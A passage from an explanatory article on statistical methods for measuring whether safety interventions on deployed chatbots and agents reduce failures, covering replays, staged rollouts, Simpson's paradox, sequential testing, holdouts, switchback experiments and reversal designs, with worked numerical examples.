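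OpenAI's claim about catching misaligned actions is less vulnerable to this problem than a claim about having fewer of them. If ten actions recur in a replay and the monitor catches eight, it has caught 80% no matter how many other runs went well. But to show that the new safeguards catch more than the old ones, OpenAI would need to measure both on comparable actions.

Replaying only failures also hides any new failures the intervention causes. In the paired example, a developer who tried the new version only on the old version's 200 failures would see 120 failures, a 40% cut. The true cut is 25%, because the new version also fails on 30 requests the old one handled safely. To find these new failures, the developer also has to replay a random sample of the successful runs.

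### What a replay leaves out

An agent's run depends on files, websites and other programs that may have changed by the time it is replayed. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which tried to reproduce 536 failures of multi-agent systems, describes a replay in which Wikipedia's server refused a request it had answered in the original run. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) checks for such problems by comparing runs restarted from the beginning with ordinary runs of the same task.

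Giving an untested agent access to live systems can also be dangerous. When Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI employees to forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour, they had another model simulate the tools' responses. This simulator could consult the original run, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. They then showed a model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids. The original run is less useful to the simulator when the new model acts very differently from the old one, as it may after a successful intervention.

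Users cannot react to replayed responses. Suppose a filter has an independent 50% chance of blocking each harmful request, and blocked users rephrase and try again, up to three attempts in total. A replay of first attempts would show a 50% cut in harmful responses, but 87.5% of these users would eventually succeed, so the share of users who receive harmful content would fall by only 12.5%. For this reason, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which replays conversations with altered histories, limits its causal claims to the user messages already recorded.

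The prefix also contains the old version's replies. If the old model has encouraged a user's delusion for ten messages, the new one has to continue a conversation it might have handled differently from the start. *TurnFlow* (2026) found that reusing conversations recorded with another model could substantially raise or lower a model's score. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts when they simulated several turns.

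Replaying deliberately chosen hard cases doesn't give production rates either. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the share of unsafe responses about non-violent wrongdoing on Challenging Prompts fell from 7.7% to zero, but the production rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. For violent wrongdoing, the unsafe share on that test rose from 2.1% to 2.9%, while the production rate fell by about a third.

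In its May 2026 update on sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 50% in long, deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. If that is a relative increase, the reduction in failures depends on the starting share of safe responses, which OpenAI did not give. A rise from 60% to 90% would cut failures by 75%, while a rise from 20% to 30% would cut them by 12.5%.

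## Measuring during a staged rollout

A replay cannot show how people will react to a new version, so most developers also release it gradually. They first send it a small share of live traffic, a step called canarying, and raise the share in stages if nothing goes wrong. As Google's *Canarying Releases* points out, a defect that breaks 20% of the new version's requests will break only 1% of all requests if that version handles 5% of traffic.

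As in an A/B test, engineers compare the canary with traffic served by the old version over the same period. Google warns that the two groups can affect each other, for example through a shared database.

*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) reports that an average experiment at LinkedIn took four stages of about six days each to reach all users, and that staff had been spending almost as long at 5% of users as at 50%. It recommends small early stages to limit harm, without waiting for statistical significance, then at least a week at 50% to measure the effect. The variance of the estimated difference is proportional to 1 / (q(1 − q)), where q is the treated share, so it is 2.8 times as large at 10% as at 50%.

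The developer has to choose at random who gets the new version at every stage, including the first, which might otherwise be limited to employees or volunteers.

### Pooling the stages can reverse the answer

Suppose a chatbot has 1 million conversations a week and an intervention truly cuts failures by 25%. The developer applies it to 10% of traffic in the first week and 90% in the second. In the second week, a new jailbreak doubles the baseline failure rate from 20 to 40 per 100,000 conversations.

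| Period | Untreated conversations | Untreated failures | Untreated rate | Treated conversations | Treated failures | Treated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 900,000 | 180 | 20 | 100,000 | 15 | 15 |
| Week 2 | 100,000 | 40 | 40 | 900,000 | 270 | 30 |
| Both weeks | 1,000,000 | 220 | 22 | 1,000,000 | 285 | 28.5 |

The effect ratio is 0.75 in each week, but the pooled failure rates are 28.5 with the intervention and 22 without it, so the intervention appears to raise failures by 30%. This happens because most treated conversations took place in the bad week and most untreated ones in the good week. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled ratio runs from 1.09 to 1.54, so the developer would wrongly find a statistically significant increase in failures.

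This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Crook, Frasca and colleagues, 2009) warns that gradual releases at Microsoft made it easy to pick the wrong winner this way. *Best of Three Worlds* (2024) describes a marketing test in which an algorithm moved traffic towards whichever of two messages had the higher running average. Message A ended up with nearly all the traffic, although message B did better on most days.

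To avoid the reversal, the developer compares the groups within each week and then combines the comparisons. The Mantel-Haenszel method, a standard way to do this, estimates the effect ratio as

Σ (treated failures × untreated conversations / all conversations) / Σ (untreated failures × treated conversations / all conversations)

where each sum runs over the weeks. Here it gives (13.5 + 27) / (18 + 36), or 0.75, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.99. An even split in both weeks would have narrowed the interval to 0.63–0.89. If the treated share changes in the middle of a week, the developer should treat the two parts of the week as separate periods.

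The within-stage estimates can also reveal interference. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) describes a LinkedIn test in which the estimated difference shrank as more users received the change. A chatbot filter could produce the same pattern if people stop sharing a jailbreak once it fails for most of them, because untreated users would then have fewer failures too. But a changing difference alone doesn't show interference, because the difference also grows with the baseline, as in the table.

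### Releasing to groups in random order

A developer who has to switch each organisation as a whole can randomise the order of the switches. In this *stepped-wedge* design, every organisation starts on the old version, and the organisations move to the new one in turn until all have it.

| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | New | New | New |
| B | Old | Old | New | New |
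| C | Old | Old | Old | New |

The treated share rises every week, so comparing all the "new" cells with all the "old" ones would repeat the pooling error. Michael Hussey and James Hughes proposed the standard model for this design in 2007:

Y(i, j, k) = μ + α(i) + β(j) + θ × X(i, j) + e(i, j, k)

Y is the outcome of conversation k in group i and period j, for example 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. X is 1 if the group has the intervention in that period and 0 if it does not. The other terms contain the model's assumptions:

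- μ is the average level of the outcome.
- α(i) is the gap between group i and the average. The model treats these gaps as random draws from a normal distribution and assumes that each stays the same throughout the study.
- β(j) is the period term, which captures drift. It can take any value in each period, but it has to be the same for every group.
- θ is the effect of the intervention. It appears in full as soon as a group switches, and it is the same for all groups and never grows or fades.
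- e is the remaining variation, which the model assumes to be independent from one conversation to the next.

The assumption that all groups share the same period term is often the least plausible one for failure rates. If a jailbreak doubles every group's rate, a group at 10 failures per 100,000 rises by 10, while a group at 100 rises by 100. Modelling the logarithm of the rate fixes this, because doubling then adds the same amount to every group. In that model, the intervention multiplies the failure rate by e^θ. The log model still fails if the jailbreak spreads among one customer's staff and not another's.

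With few organisations, the developer can base a test on the random order in which they switch. If six organisations switch in three pairs, there are 90 possible orders. The developer calculates the estimate under each order and checks how extreme the real one is among the 90. This test doesn't rely on the statistical model's assumptions, but its p-value can never be lower than 1/90, or about 1.1%.

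### When already treated groups serve as controls

Economists usually analyse staggered releases with *two-way fixed-effects regression*. Like the Hussey and Hughes model, it has a term for each group, a term for each period and a single effect, but it does not assume that the group terms come from a normal distribution. Its estimate can be badly wrong when the effect changes with time since the switch.

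Suppose the baseline failure rate is 40 per 100,000 in week 1, 50 in week 2 and 60 in week 3. The intervention prevents 5 failures per 100,000 in a group's first week with it and 15 in the group's second, perhaps because users gradually stop trying requests that no longer work. One group starts using the intervention in week 2 and another in week 3.

| Observed rate per 100,000 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
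|---|---|---|---|
| Early group (switches in week 2) | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| Late group (switches in week 3) | 40 | 50 | 55 |

With two groups and three weeks, the regression averages two comparisons. Between weeks 1 and 2, the early group's rate rises by 5 and the late group's by 10, which correctly gives an effect of −5. Between weeks 2 and 3, the late group's rate rises by 5 while the early group's stays flat, which gives an effect of +5. This second comparison uses the early group as a control, although the intervention is still lowering its failure rate. The two effects average to zero, even though the intervention lowered the failure rate in every treated week.

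If the effect instead fades from 15 to 5, the same regression gives a reduction of 20, which is larger than the effect ever was. Randomizing the order does not prevent either error. The Hussey and Hughes model is subject to both errors too, because it also has a single θ.

Ulloa-Pérez, Bair and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions*, review four estimators that allow the effect to vary. The first estimates a separate effect for each group in each period, using as controls only groups that never receive the intervention or have not yet received it. The interaction-weighted estimator estimates separate effects by group and time since the switch, then averages them, weighting by group size. Its reference is usually the last group to switch or a group that never does. A two-stage method estimates the group and period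 terms from untreated observations alone, predicts what the treated groups' rates would have been without the intervention, and compares the predictions with the observed rates. The fourth, a two-way Mundlak regression, also lets effects differ by group and period.

In the example, an estimator that uses only untreated controls gives the correct −5 for week 2, but it cannot estimate anything for week 3 because nobody is left without the intervention. These methods also need a reasonable number of groups. In simulations, Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues found that they tended to perform poorly with few groups. The methods still assume that the groups' baselines would have moved in parallel without the intervention. That assumption is harder to defend when the rollout order was not random, as in the Hawaiian health insurer's payment programme that prompted the study, where the first providers to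 join were more often urban.

### Borrowing controls from earlier periods

Late in a rollout, few untreated conversations remain. In the pooling example, the control group had only 40 failures in the second week, so a developer might want to add the 180 from the first week. Medical statisticians disagree about a similar choice in platform trials, which test several treatments against a shared control group and let treatments join or leave during the trial. Patients who entered the control group before a treatment joined are that treatment's *non-concurrent controls*.

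Including control patients who joined before the new treatment was available can make the results more precise, because the trial gets more information from each control patient and can assign more new patients to treatments. But those early patients had no chance of receiving the new treatment, so randomisation does not make them comparable with the patients who had that chance. The disease, the other care available or the kind of patient joining the trial may have changed since.

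Some statisticians propose a compromise that uses the early controls but adds period terms to the model. Suppose a developer tests two filters, and each version of the chatbot has 1 million conversations a month. The baseline failure rate rises from 20 per 100,000 conversations in the first month to 30 in the second. Filter A runs in both months and cuts failures by 20%. Filter B starts in the second month and cuts failures by 25%. The table compares ways to estimate B's effect and gives the variance of each log effect ratio relative to the first row.

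| Controls for filter B | Estimated effect of B | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| Second month only | 25% cut | 1.00 |
| Both months pooled | 10% cut | 0.83 |
| Both months, with period terms | 25% cut | 0.92 |
| Both months, with period terms, if A stops working in month 2 | 28% cut | 0.91 |

Pooling hides more than half of the effect. The period terms remove this bias because filter A's failures also rose by half, which helps the model estimate the drift. But the model assumes drift multiplies every version's failure rate by the same factor. If filter A stops working in the second month, its rate rises faster than the baseline, and the model overestimates both the drift and filter B's effect.

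If only the control group had run in both months, the early controls would have helped estimate only the period terms, not the intervention's effect. A Bayesian method called the time machine lets them contribute by assuming that neighbouring periods have similar baselines. This assumption is reasonable in clinical trials when the patient population changes slowly, but a jailbreak can double an AI system's failure rate within days.

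For most developers, the period-adjusted model reduces the variance too little to justify its extra assumption. Enlarging the second month's control group by about a fifth would reduce the variance as much. Borrowing makes more sense when opportunities are scarce, but the developer should still report the concurrent comparison beside the adjusted one.

### Checking the results repeatedly

During a rollout, engineers want to check for harm every hour or every minute. If they repeat an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it rises with further checks. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that Netflix's developers were repeatedly running tests meant to be used once.

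Netflix researchers have published several tests that remain valid however often someone looks. The one best suited to counting failures comes from Lindon and Malek, in *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data*. It looks only at which group each new failure comes from. If a share ρ of traffic gets the new version and the effect ratio is R, the chance that the next failure comes from the treated group is

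ρR / (ρR + 1 − ρ)

The baseline does not appear in this formula, so drift that affects both groups equally cancels out. If the intervention has no effect, R is 1 and the chance is ρ.

The developer starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every failure. For each failure, the developer uses the earlier failures to predict the probability that it would come from its group: (1 + earlier failures in that group) / (2 + all earlier failures). The developer then divides this probability by the group's share of traffic and multiplies the score by the result. When the score reaches 20, the developer stops and concludes that the versions differ.

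The score works like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the versions fail equally often, each bet on which version will fail next breaks even on average. A gambler who starts with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. So if an alarm is raised only when the score reaches 20 times its starting value, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however many times the score is checked.

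The next table follows a harmful update with an even split of traffic.

| Failures, new version | Failures, old version | Score | p-value from a single exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.1 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.035 |
| 16 | 3 | 27.1 | 0.004 |

An engineer who kept repeating the exact test would have stopped by 12 failures to 3. The sequential test needs stronger evidence and crosses the threshold at 16 to 3.

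The same calculation gives a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every moment. To find the current interval, the developer runs the test against every possible effect ratio, not just 1, and keeps those with scores below 20. At 16 failures to 3, the interval runs from 1.05 to about 66. That is enough to stop the rollout, but the interval is too wide to show much about how harmful the update is.

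In one Netflix canary test, Lindon and Malek applied the method to the number of times a film or programme started playing successfully. Within a second, the confidence sequence showed that the new software produced fewer successful starts than the old. Engineers cancelled the release, which would have affected about 60% of devices. Netflix could act so fast because successful starts are very common. With rare safety failures, the same test may take days or weeks.

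The test assumes that the treated share stays fixed. A staged rollout changes that share, so the developer should restart the counts at each stage, use the new share, and multiply the stages' scores together. Like the exact tests, the test also assumes that failures are independent, so the developer should count only each user's first failure.

The interval for the effect ratio also assumes that the ratio stays constant. Lindon and Kallus (2024) drop that assumption in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*. Their method tracks the expected total number of events in each group so far and the difference between those totals.

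### Stopping for harm and claiming a benefit

A rule for stopping the rollout because of harm should trigger quickly on limited evidence, since a false alarm usually only causes a delay. A claim of benefit should rest on a planned analysis of a larger sample, because if the claim is wrong, the developer may keep an ineffective safeguard for years.

*How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, by Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues, describes a rule of the first kind. Airbnb's automated rollout system shuts down an experiment if an important measure falls by more than 20% with an adjusted p-value of 0.01 or less. The rule applies only during the first 24 hours, after which staff rely on fuller results.

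A similar rule would rarely catch a rise in severe safety failures. In the running example of a chatbot with 5 million conversations a week, a 1% canary has about 7,100 conversations in its first day and would be expected to have 1.4 failures at the baseline rate. The developer would need to see at least 6 failures to get a p-value below 0.01. Even if the new version doubled the failure rate, there would be only a 7% chance of that many. A day without an alarm is therefore very weak evidence that the new version is safe, and no evidence that it is safer than the old one. Signs of trouble that occur more often, such as crashes, complaints or a jump in refusals, are more useful in the first stage.

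To support a claim of benefit, the developer can fix the length of the 50% stage in advance and analyse the data once. Alternatively, the developer can use a confidence sequence and require its upper limit to fall below 1, or below 0.9 if a cut of less than 10% would not be worthwhile. Being able to stop at any time requires more data. For a true cut of 25%, the sequential test described above typically needs about 580 failures across the two groups, compared with 385 in the fixed plan from the A/B testing example. Lindon and Malek note that developers can detect small effects sooner by choosing predictions that start closer to no effect, but large effects then take longer to detect.

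The developer also needs a rule for ending a test that finds nothing. Otherwise, a sequential test of a harmless change may run forever. Lindon and colleagues add a rule that stops the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter.

### Holdouts and fading effects

After a full release, evaluators cannot tell from a rise in the failure rate alone whether users have learned to get around the intervention. Suppose the rate was 15 per 100,000 at launch and 18 six months later. The rate without the intervention may have stayed at 20 while the reduction from the intervention shrank from 25% to 10%, or it may have risen to 24 while the reduction stayed at 25%. With a holdout, the small random group that keeps the old behaviour, evaluators could distinguish the two cases, because the holdout's failure rate would be 20 in the first and 24 in the second.

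Measuring a rare failure rate precisely with a holdout takes a long time. In the running example, a 5% holdout has 250,000 conversations a week and about 50 failures. The table shows what the developer could conclude if the reduction in the failure rate really had shrunk from 25% to 10%.

| Length of each measurement period | Effect ratio at launch | Effect ratio six months later | Later ratio divided by earlier |
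|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.75 (0.65–0.87) | 0.90 (0.78–1.04) | 1.20 (0.98–1.47) |
| 13 weeks | 0.75 (0.69–0.81) | 0.90 (0.83–0.97) | 1.20 (1.07–1.34) |

The developer cannot rule out that the effect stayed the same when comparing four-week periods, but the fading is clear over 13-week periods. A 5% holdout could also allow about 12 failures a week at launch that the intervention would have prevented, so the developer should decide beforehand what to measure and when to end the holdout. Xu and colleagues found that most long-term holdouts at LinkedIn ended without anyone learning from them.

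The holdout should receive every other update to the chatbot. If it stays on last year's model, the comparison measures a year of changes instead of one intervention. New users also have to enter it at random, or it will come to represent only long-standing customers. Even a well-run holdout may understate the effect if protecting the other 95% of users discourages people from sharing jailbreaks, since this lowers the holdout's failure rate too.

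A developer without a holdout can still learn how an intervention's effect changes over time by releasing it to users in random order. In any later week, users who got the intervention first have had it longer than those who got it last. If the system fails more often for the early users, the effect probably fades with individual experience. This comparison cannot detect a workaround that spreads to everyone at once, because both groups' failure rates would rise together.

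## Switching the whole system on and off at random times

A/B tests and staged rollouts compare treated users with untreated users in the same weeks. The comparison is biased when one user's assignment affects another user's failures, which is called interference. Interference is especially likely with deliberate misuse, because someone whose request the new version blocks can try again from an untreated account.

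In a hypothetical experiment, two equal groups would each have 500 failures from misuse without the intervention. The intervention stops 200 of them in the treated group, but 100 of these recur through untreated accounts. The treated group then has 300 failures and the untreated group has 600, so the intervention appears to reduce failures by 50%. The true reduction is 40%, because the intervention would stop 200 of the 500 failures in each group if everyone had it and blocked users had nowhere to move. An analyst couldn't detect this error from the counts alone, because a filter that really halved a baseline of 600 would produce the same counts.

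One remedy is to assign users in whole clusters, such as organisations or countries. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (Missault, Masoero and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard approach when experimenters worry about interference. If only 10 of the displaced failures crossed into an untreated cluster, the experiment would show 300 failures against 510, a 41% reduction. Assigning by cluster is enough when people rarely move between clusters and there are enough clusters for a precise estimate. A public chatbot may meet neither condition, since anyone can open another account and jailbreaks spread across borders.

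The developer can instead change the system for everyone at once, which leaves no untreated accounts to move to. In a *switchback experiment*, the developer divides time into blocks and decides at random, for each block, whether the whole system has the intervention. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces the method to the 1930s and 1940s, when researchers alternated the diets of dairy cows to see how milk yields changed. Ride-hailing companies now use switchbacks to test prices, because a new fare for some drivers changes how many passengers are left for the others.

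### Twenty-eight days of coin flips

In this example, a chatbot has 5 million conversations a week, and the developer flips a coin at midnight on each of 28 days. If the coin lands heads, the developer turns a filter on for everyone until the next midnight. A wave of misuse arrives in the third week. The table gives each day's failure rate per 100,000 conversations.

| Week | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
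|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 off | 15 off | 13 on | 13 on | 18 off | 14 on | 10 on |
| 2 | 11 on | 16 off | 19 off | 13 on | 17 off | 15 off | 13 on |
| 3 | 17 on | 28 off | 26 on | 35 off | 31 off | 21 on | 18 on |
| 4 | 20 off | 14 on | 13 on | 17 off | 16 off | 14 on | 16 off |

The 14 days with the filter average 15 failures per 100,000 and the 14 days without it average 20, so the difference is −5 and the effect ratio is 0.75. Because coin flips set the schedule, drift favours neither state on average over many possible schedules. But it can favour one state by chance in a single schedule, and here the three worst days all happened to be days without the filter.

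A *randomisation test* shows how easily such luck could produce the result. If the filter had no effect at any time, each day's failure rate would have been the same whichever way the coin landed. The developer therefore keeps the 28 rates fixed, draws thousands of new schedules by the same coin-flip rule, and recalculates the difference for each. About 2% of schedules give a difference of at least 5 in either direction, so the p-value is about 0.02. Because the test relies only on the randomness of the coin flips, it doesn't require a model of drift or weekly cycles, or independent failures.

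The estimate is still imprecise. Its standard error, based on the spread of the daily rates, is about 2.1 per 100,000, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 1 to 9. If the developer treated all 20 million conversations as independent, the interval would run from 3.8 to 6.2, which is far too narrow because the coin was flipped only 28 times. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives a similar example from ride-hailing, in which 20,000 requests divided into 20 blocks provide only 20 independent assignments.

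An A/B test on the same traffic could give an interval much closer to the narrow one, because the wave would have hit both groups at once. A switchback is therefore worth its loss of precision only if interference would probably cause a larger error in the A/B test. A switchback also needs many blocks. Four coin flips allow only 16 possible schedules, which means a two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 12.5%, so an experiment with a few long phases needs other evidence.

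### Carryover and burn-in

In the example, the filter's effect started and stopped exactly at midnight. Suppose instead that it takes six hours to appear after the filter goes on and six hours to disappear after it goes off. The failure rate between midnight and 6 a.m. depends on the previous day's coin flip. On average, half of the days with the filter begin as if it were off, and half of the days without it begin as if it were on. Both kinds of day have the same average failure rate during those hours, so a quarter of each day contributes nothing to the estimated difference. The estimated reduction is 3.75 per 100,000 instead of the true 5, or 19% instead of 25%.

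The simplest remedy is to discard the first six hours of every block, known as the *burn-in period*. This removes the bias but loses a quarter of the data. Precision falls only slightly here because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between days. Random variation in the failure counts makes up only about 8% of the variance, so discarding a quarter of the conversations raises the total variance by about 3%.

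Burn-in also changes which hours the estimate covers. If every block starts at midnight, the developer always discards the hours after midnight and never measures the effect at night. Hu and Wager propose an estimator that avoids this by discarding a block's early hours only when the intervention has just switched on or off. If a fair coin decides each block, about half of the blocks continue the previous assignment, and their early hours count double to make up for those discarded. The table compares the methods for two filters that each prevent an average of 5 failures per 100,000, assuming equal traffic at all hours.

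| Hours used | Share of data kept | Estimate, if the filter always prevents 5 | Estimate, if it prevents 2 before 6 a.m. and 6 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| All but the first six of each day | 75% | 5 | 6 |
| All but the first six after a switch | about 88% | 5 | 5 |

Carryover can also make an intervention look better than it is. Suppose a chatbot would have 1,000 failures a day from misuse and a filter stops 400 of them, but half of the blocked people try once more the next day. If the filter is off that day, they succeed, and the day has 1,200 failures. Days without the filter then average 1,100 failures and days with it average 600, so a 40% cut looks like a 45% cut. This is another form of displacement, from one day to another instead of between accounts. A six-hour burn-in would not remove it, because people may return at any time of day.

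The developer should also keep the schedule secret. Otherwise, people could wait for a day when they know the filter will be off, so a future day's assignment would affect today's failures. Statisticians call this anticipation, and most analyses of switchbacks assume it does not happen.

Carryover complicates the randomisation test too. The simple version tests whether the intervention ever changes anything, even temporarily after a switch. A developer deciding whether to keep a filter usually wants to know whether leaving it on permanently differs from leaving it off. A filter might cause a burst of failures whenever it is switched on, as people probe it for weaknesses, and then have no lasting effect. The simple test could still give a small p-value in that case.

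Liu and Zhong construct a test of the permanent effect that allows for carryover of up to m periods. Before drawing the schedule, the developer groups neighbouring blocks into sections longer than m periods. Afterwards, the developer keeps only the sections in which the intervention was on throughout or off throughout, and discards the first m periods of each. The test then flips whole sections between on and off and leaves all other assignments unchanged. With daily blocks and six hours of carryover, each day can be its own section, so the test leaves out the first six hours of every day.

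Longer carryover means discarding much more data. If carryover lasts 30 hours, the sections have to be two days long. About half of the 14 sections in the example would have the same assignment on both days, and only the last 18 hours of each of those would count, so the test would use about 19% of the data.

### Choosing the length of the blocks

If the blocks are too short, carryover affects most of the data. If they are too long, the developer has few independent assignments. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, derive the best compromise when carryover lasts at most m periods. Their estimate uses only periods in which the assignment had been the same for at least the previous m periods:

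estimate = 1/(T − m) × Σ (Y × A / P(A) − Y × B / P(B))

The sum runs over all periods after the first m, T is the total number of periods, and Y is the failure rate in each period. A is 1 if the intervention was on in that period and the m periods before it, and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if the intervention was off in all of those periods, and 0 otherwise. P(A) and P(B) are the chances of such runs under the schedule, and dividing by them makes up for the periods that the estimate leaves out.

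Bojinov and colleagues look for the *minimax* design, which minimizes the estimate's variance under the worst-case pattern of outcomes. They find that the coin should be fair and each block should last m periods, except the first and last, which should last 2m. This result assumes that T is a multiple of m and at least 4m. If carryover lasts six hours and the experiment runs for 28 days, the developer would flip a coin every six hours, except during the first and last blocks, which would each last 12 hours. That gives 110 assignments instead of 28. Only about half of the hours would be used in the estimate, because an hour counts only if its block and the one before had the same assignment.

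In their simulation of the least favourable case, with 120 periods and a carryover of two, randomising every period gave a variance 26% higher than the minimax design. Randomising in blocks of three periods gave a variance only 4% higher. The developer therefore doesn't need exactly the right block length, but should avoid switching much too often.

Overestimating how long carryover lasts is safer than underestimating it. In another simulation, the true effect was 3 and carryover lasted two periods. Designing for three periods still gave the right answer on average but raised the variance by about 50%. Designing for one period gave an average estimate of about 2, which is about a third too low.

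A developer who doesn't know how long carryover lasts can run two switchbacks at separate times, each designed for a different carryover length. If carryover lasts no longer than the shorter length, both experiments estimate the same effect. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, that suggests carryover lasts longer than the shorter length. Bojinov and colleagues find that this test needs a lot of data. They simulated carryover that lasted two periods and tested whether it lasted at most one. Single runs gave a p-value of 0.35 with 120 periods and 0.16 with 1,020, and the p-value fell below 0.05 only with 2,010. They recommend experiments more than 100 times as long as the carryover, which means over 25 days if carryover lasts six hours.

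Liu and Zhong offer another way to study how long carryover lasts using a single switchback. They test possible limits on its length, from shortest to longest, and stop at the first one the data do not contradict. If the data contradict a limit of three hours but not six hours, carryover probably lasts more than three hours. It may still last more than six, because a small experiment can easily miss a weak effect.

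Carryover may also fade gradually without ever quite ending. Hu and Wager study systems in which it decays exponentially. With blocks of length L and no burn-in, the bias shrinks roughly as 1/L, because carryover contaminates a smaller share of each block. But an experiment of length T has only T/L blocks, so the variance grows as L/T. The squared error is roughly

a / L² + b × L / T

where a and b depend on the system. The error is smallest when L grows as the cube root of T, and it then falls only as T^(−1/3). Without carryover, it could fall as T^(−1/2). To halve the error, the developer would have to run the experiment for eight times as long instead of four.

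Burn-in nearly restores the faster rate. The remaining bias falls exponentially with the number of hours discarded, so the burn-in only has to grow with the logarithm of T, and the error falls roughly as √(log T / T). The ordinary burn-in estimate achieves this rate for the effect in the hours kept, which matches the overall effect only if the effect is stable enough. The estimator that discards early data only after actual switches achieves the same rate for the overall effect.

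A ride-sharing simulation that drew on New York taxi records used 100 blocks of about 67 minutes each. Discarding the first 13 minutes of each block, called the burn-in, cut the bias in estimated profit from 2.64 to 0.56 and raised the standard error only from 2.60 to 2.69. The share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value rose from 78% to 92%. Doubling the burn-in reduced the bias further but slightly increased the overall error, because the estimate became noisier.

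*Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (Xiong, Chin and Taylor, 2024) considers three sources of error besides carryover: demand follows daily and weekly cycles, outcomes close together in time are correlated, and other teams may be running experiments on the same system. Longer blocks reduce the bias from carryover but increase the variance from correlated outcomes. In the paper's data from a ride-sharing platform, the estimated effect changed sign within 56 minutes of a switch in 68% of the smoothed curves from past experiments. This can happen when, for example, a higher price first puts riders off and then attracts enough drivers to shorten the wait.

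They compared designs by adding effects drawn from these curves to historical data. Balancing the schedule reduced the error most. In a balanced two-week experiment, the second week reverses the first, so if the intervention is on at 6 p.m. on the first Friday, it is off at 6 p.m. on the second Friday. The average block length mattered less, and the exact switching times mattered least. The best design used balanced blocks of random length, averaging 112 minutes. Its mean squared error was 33% lower than that of the platform's existing design, which was also balanced but used fixed 56-minute blocks.

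Switching at random intervals helps because two teams that both switch every 56 minutes can end up measuring each other's changes. A fixed schedule can also line up with a daily cycle, so a filter that alternates every 12 hours might always be on during the day and off at night. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) makes the time between switches the main design choice and lets the chance of switching depend on how long it has been since the last switch.

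In the 28-day example, the developer could flip a coin for each day of the first two weeks, then use the opposite setting on the matching day two weeks later. This would remove the effect of regular weekend patterns but not of the wave of misuse, which came only once. The randomisation test would then have to draw its schedules the same way, with 14 coin flips instead of 28.

A developer with several separate deployments can protect against a wave that hits all of them. Missault and colleagues switch many units at random while keeping a fixed share treated at every moment and treating each unit equally often. In their simulations and e-commerce data, this gave more precise estimates than switching each unit independently. The method assumes that treating one unit does not affect another, so people must not be able to move between deployments.

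### Which AI interventions suit a switchback

This design works best for interventions that keep no record of earlier traffic and can start and stop within seconds, such as an output filter that checks each reply separately or a rule that routes sensitive requests to another model. The main technical carryover comes from conversations in progress at the switch, which may contain replies from both versions. The developer can discard data from a burn-in period longer than most conversations, and exclude any conversation that began before the switch. People who postpone their attempts until a later period can still cause carryover.

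A monitor that suspends accounts is a poor candidate for this design. Suspended users stay away after the monitor is switched off, so failures remain low in the blocks without it and the estimate understates the benefit.

Interventions that users learn from have a similar problem. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows how a model's replies can change what people ask next. In the paper's example, users first ask for a routine email and try something harder only if the reply is excellent. The new model is at least as good as the old one on both kinds of request, but its overall success rate is lower (81% against 87%) because its better replies lead users to make harder requests.

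If the system switched models between the two requests, those harder requests would go to the old model. On Li's numbers, the old model would succeed with 83% of second requests if it had also answered the first, but only 37% if the new model had answered the first. A safety intervention could have a similar effect if it taught people which requests were worth trying. Li also notes that habits formed under an old model can hide an improvement, because users have stopped asking for what the old model did badly. Discarding early data may not help, since the behavior of the two models' users can become more different over time.

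Agents with long-lived memory are unsuitable for the same reason. An agent may save a note or file while a safeguard is off and act on it days later when the safeguard is on. Clearing its memory at every switch would stop this, but the developer would then be testing a different product. Bojinov and colleagues warn that when carryover lasts nearly as long as the experiment, their estimate usually varies too much to be useful.

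## Withdrawing and restoring an intervention

A switchback needs many short blocks, but developers can't switch some interventions on and off that often. A retrained model may take a day to deploy everywhere, and users may take another week to get used to it. A developer can instead measure the failure rate over four phases of a week or more each, first without the intervention, then after introducing it, after withdrawing it and after restoring it.

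A study that withdraws and then restores an intervention uses a *reversal design*. The design comes from behaviour analysis, a branch of psychology that often studies one person at a time. *Some current dimensions of applied behavior analysis* (Baer, Wolf and Risley, 1968) gave an early account of it. The researcher measures a behaviour until it looks stable, then introduces a treatment. If the behaviour changes, the researcher withdraws the treatment to see whether the change disappears, then reintroduces it to see whether the change comes back. Phases without the treatment are labelled A and phases with it are labelled B, so an ABA study ends with the treatment withdrawn and an ABAB study ends with it restored.

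### Separating the effect from drift

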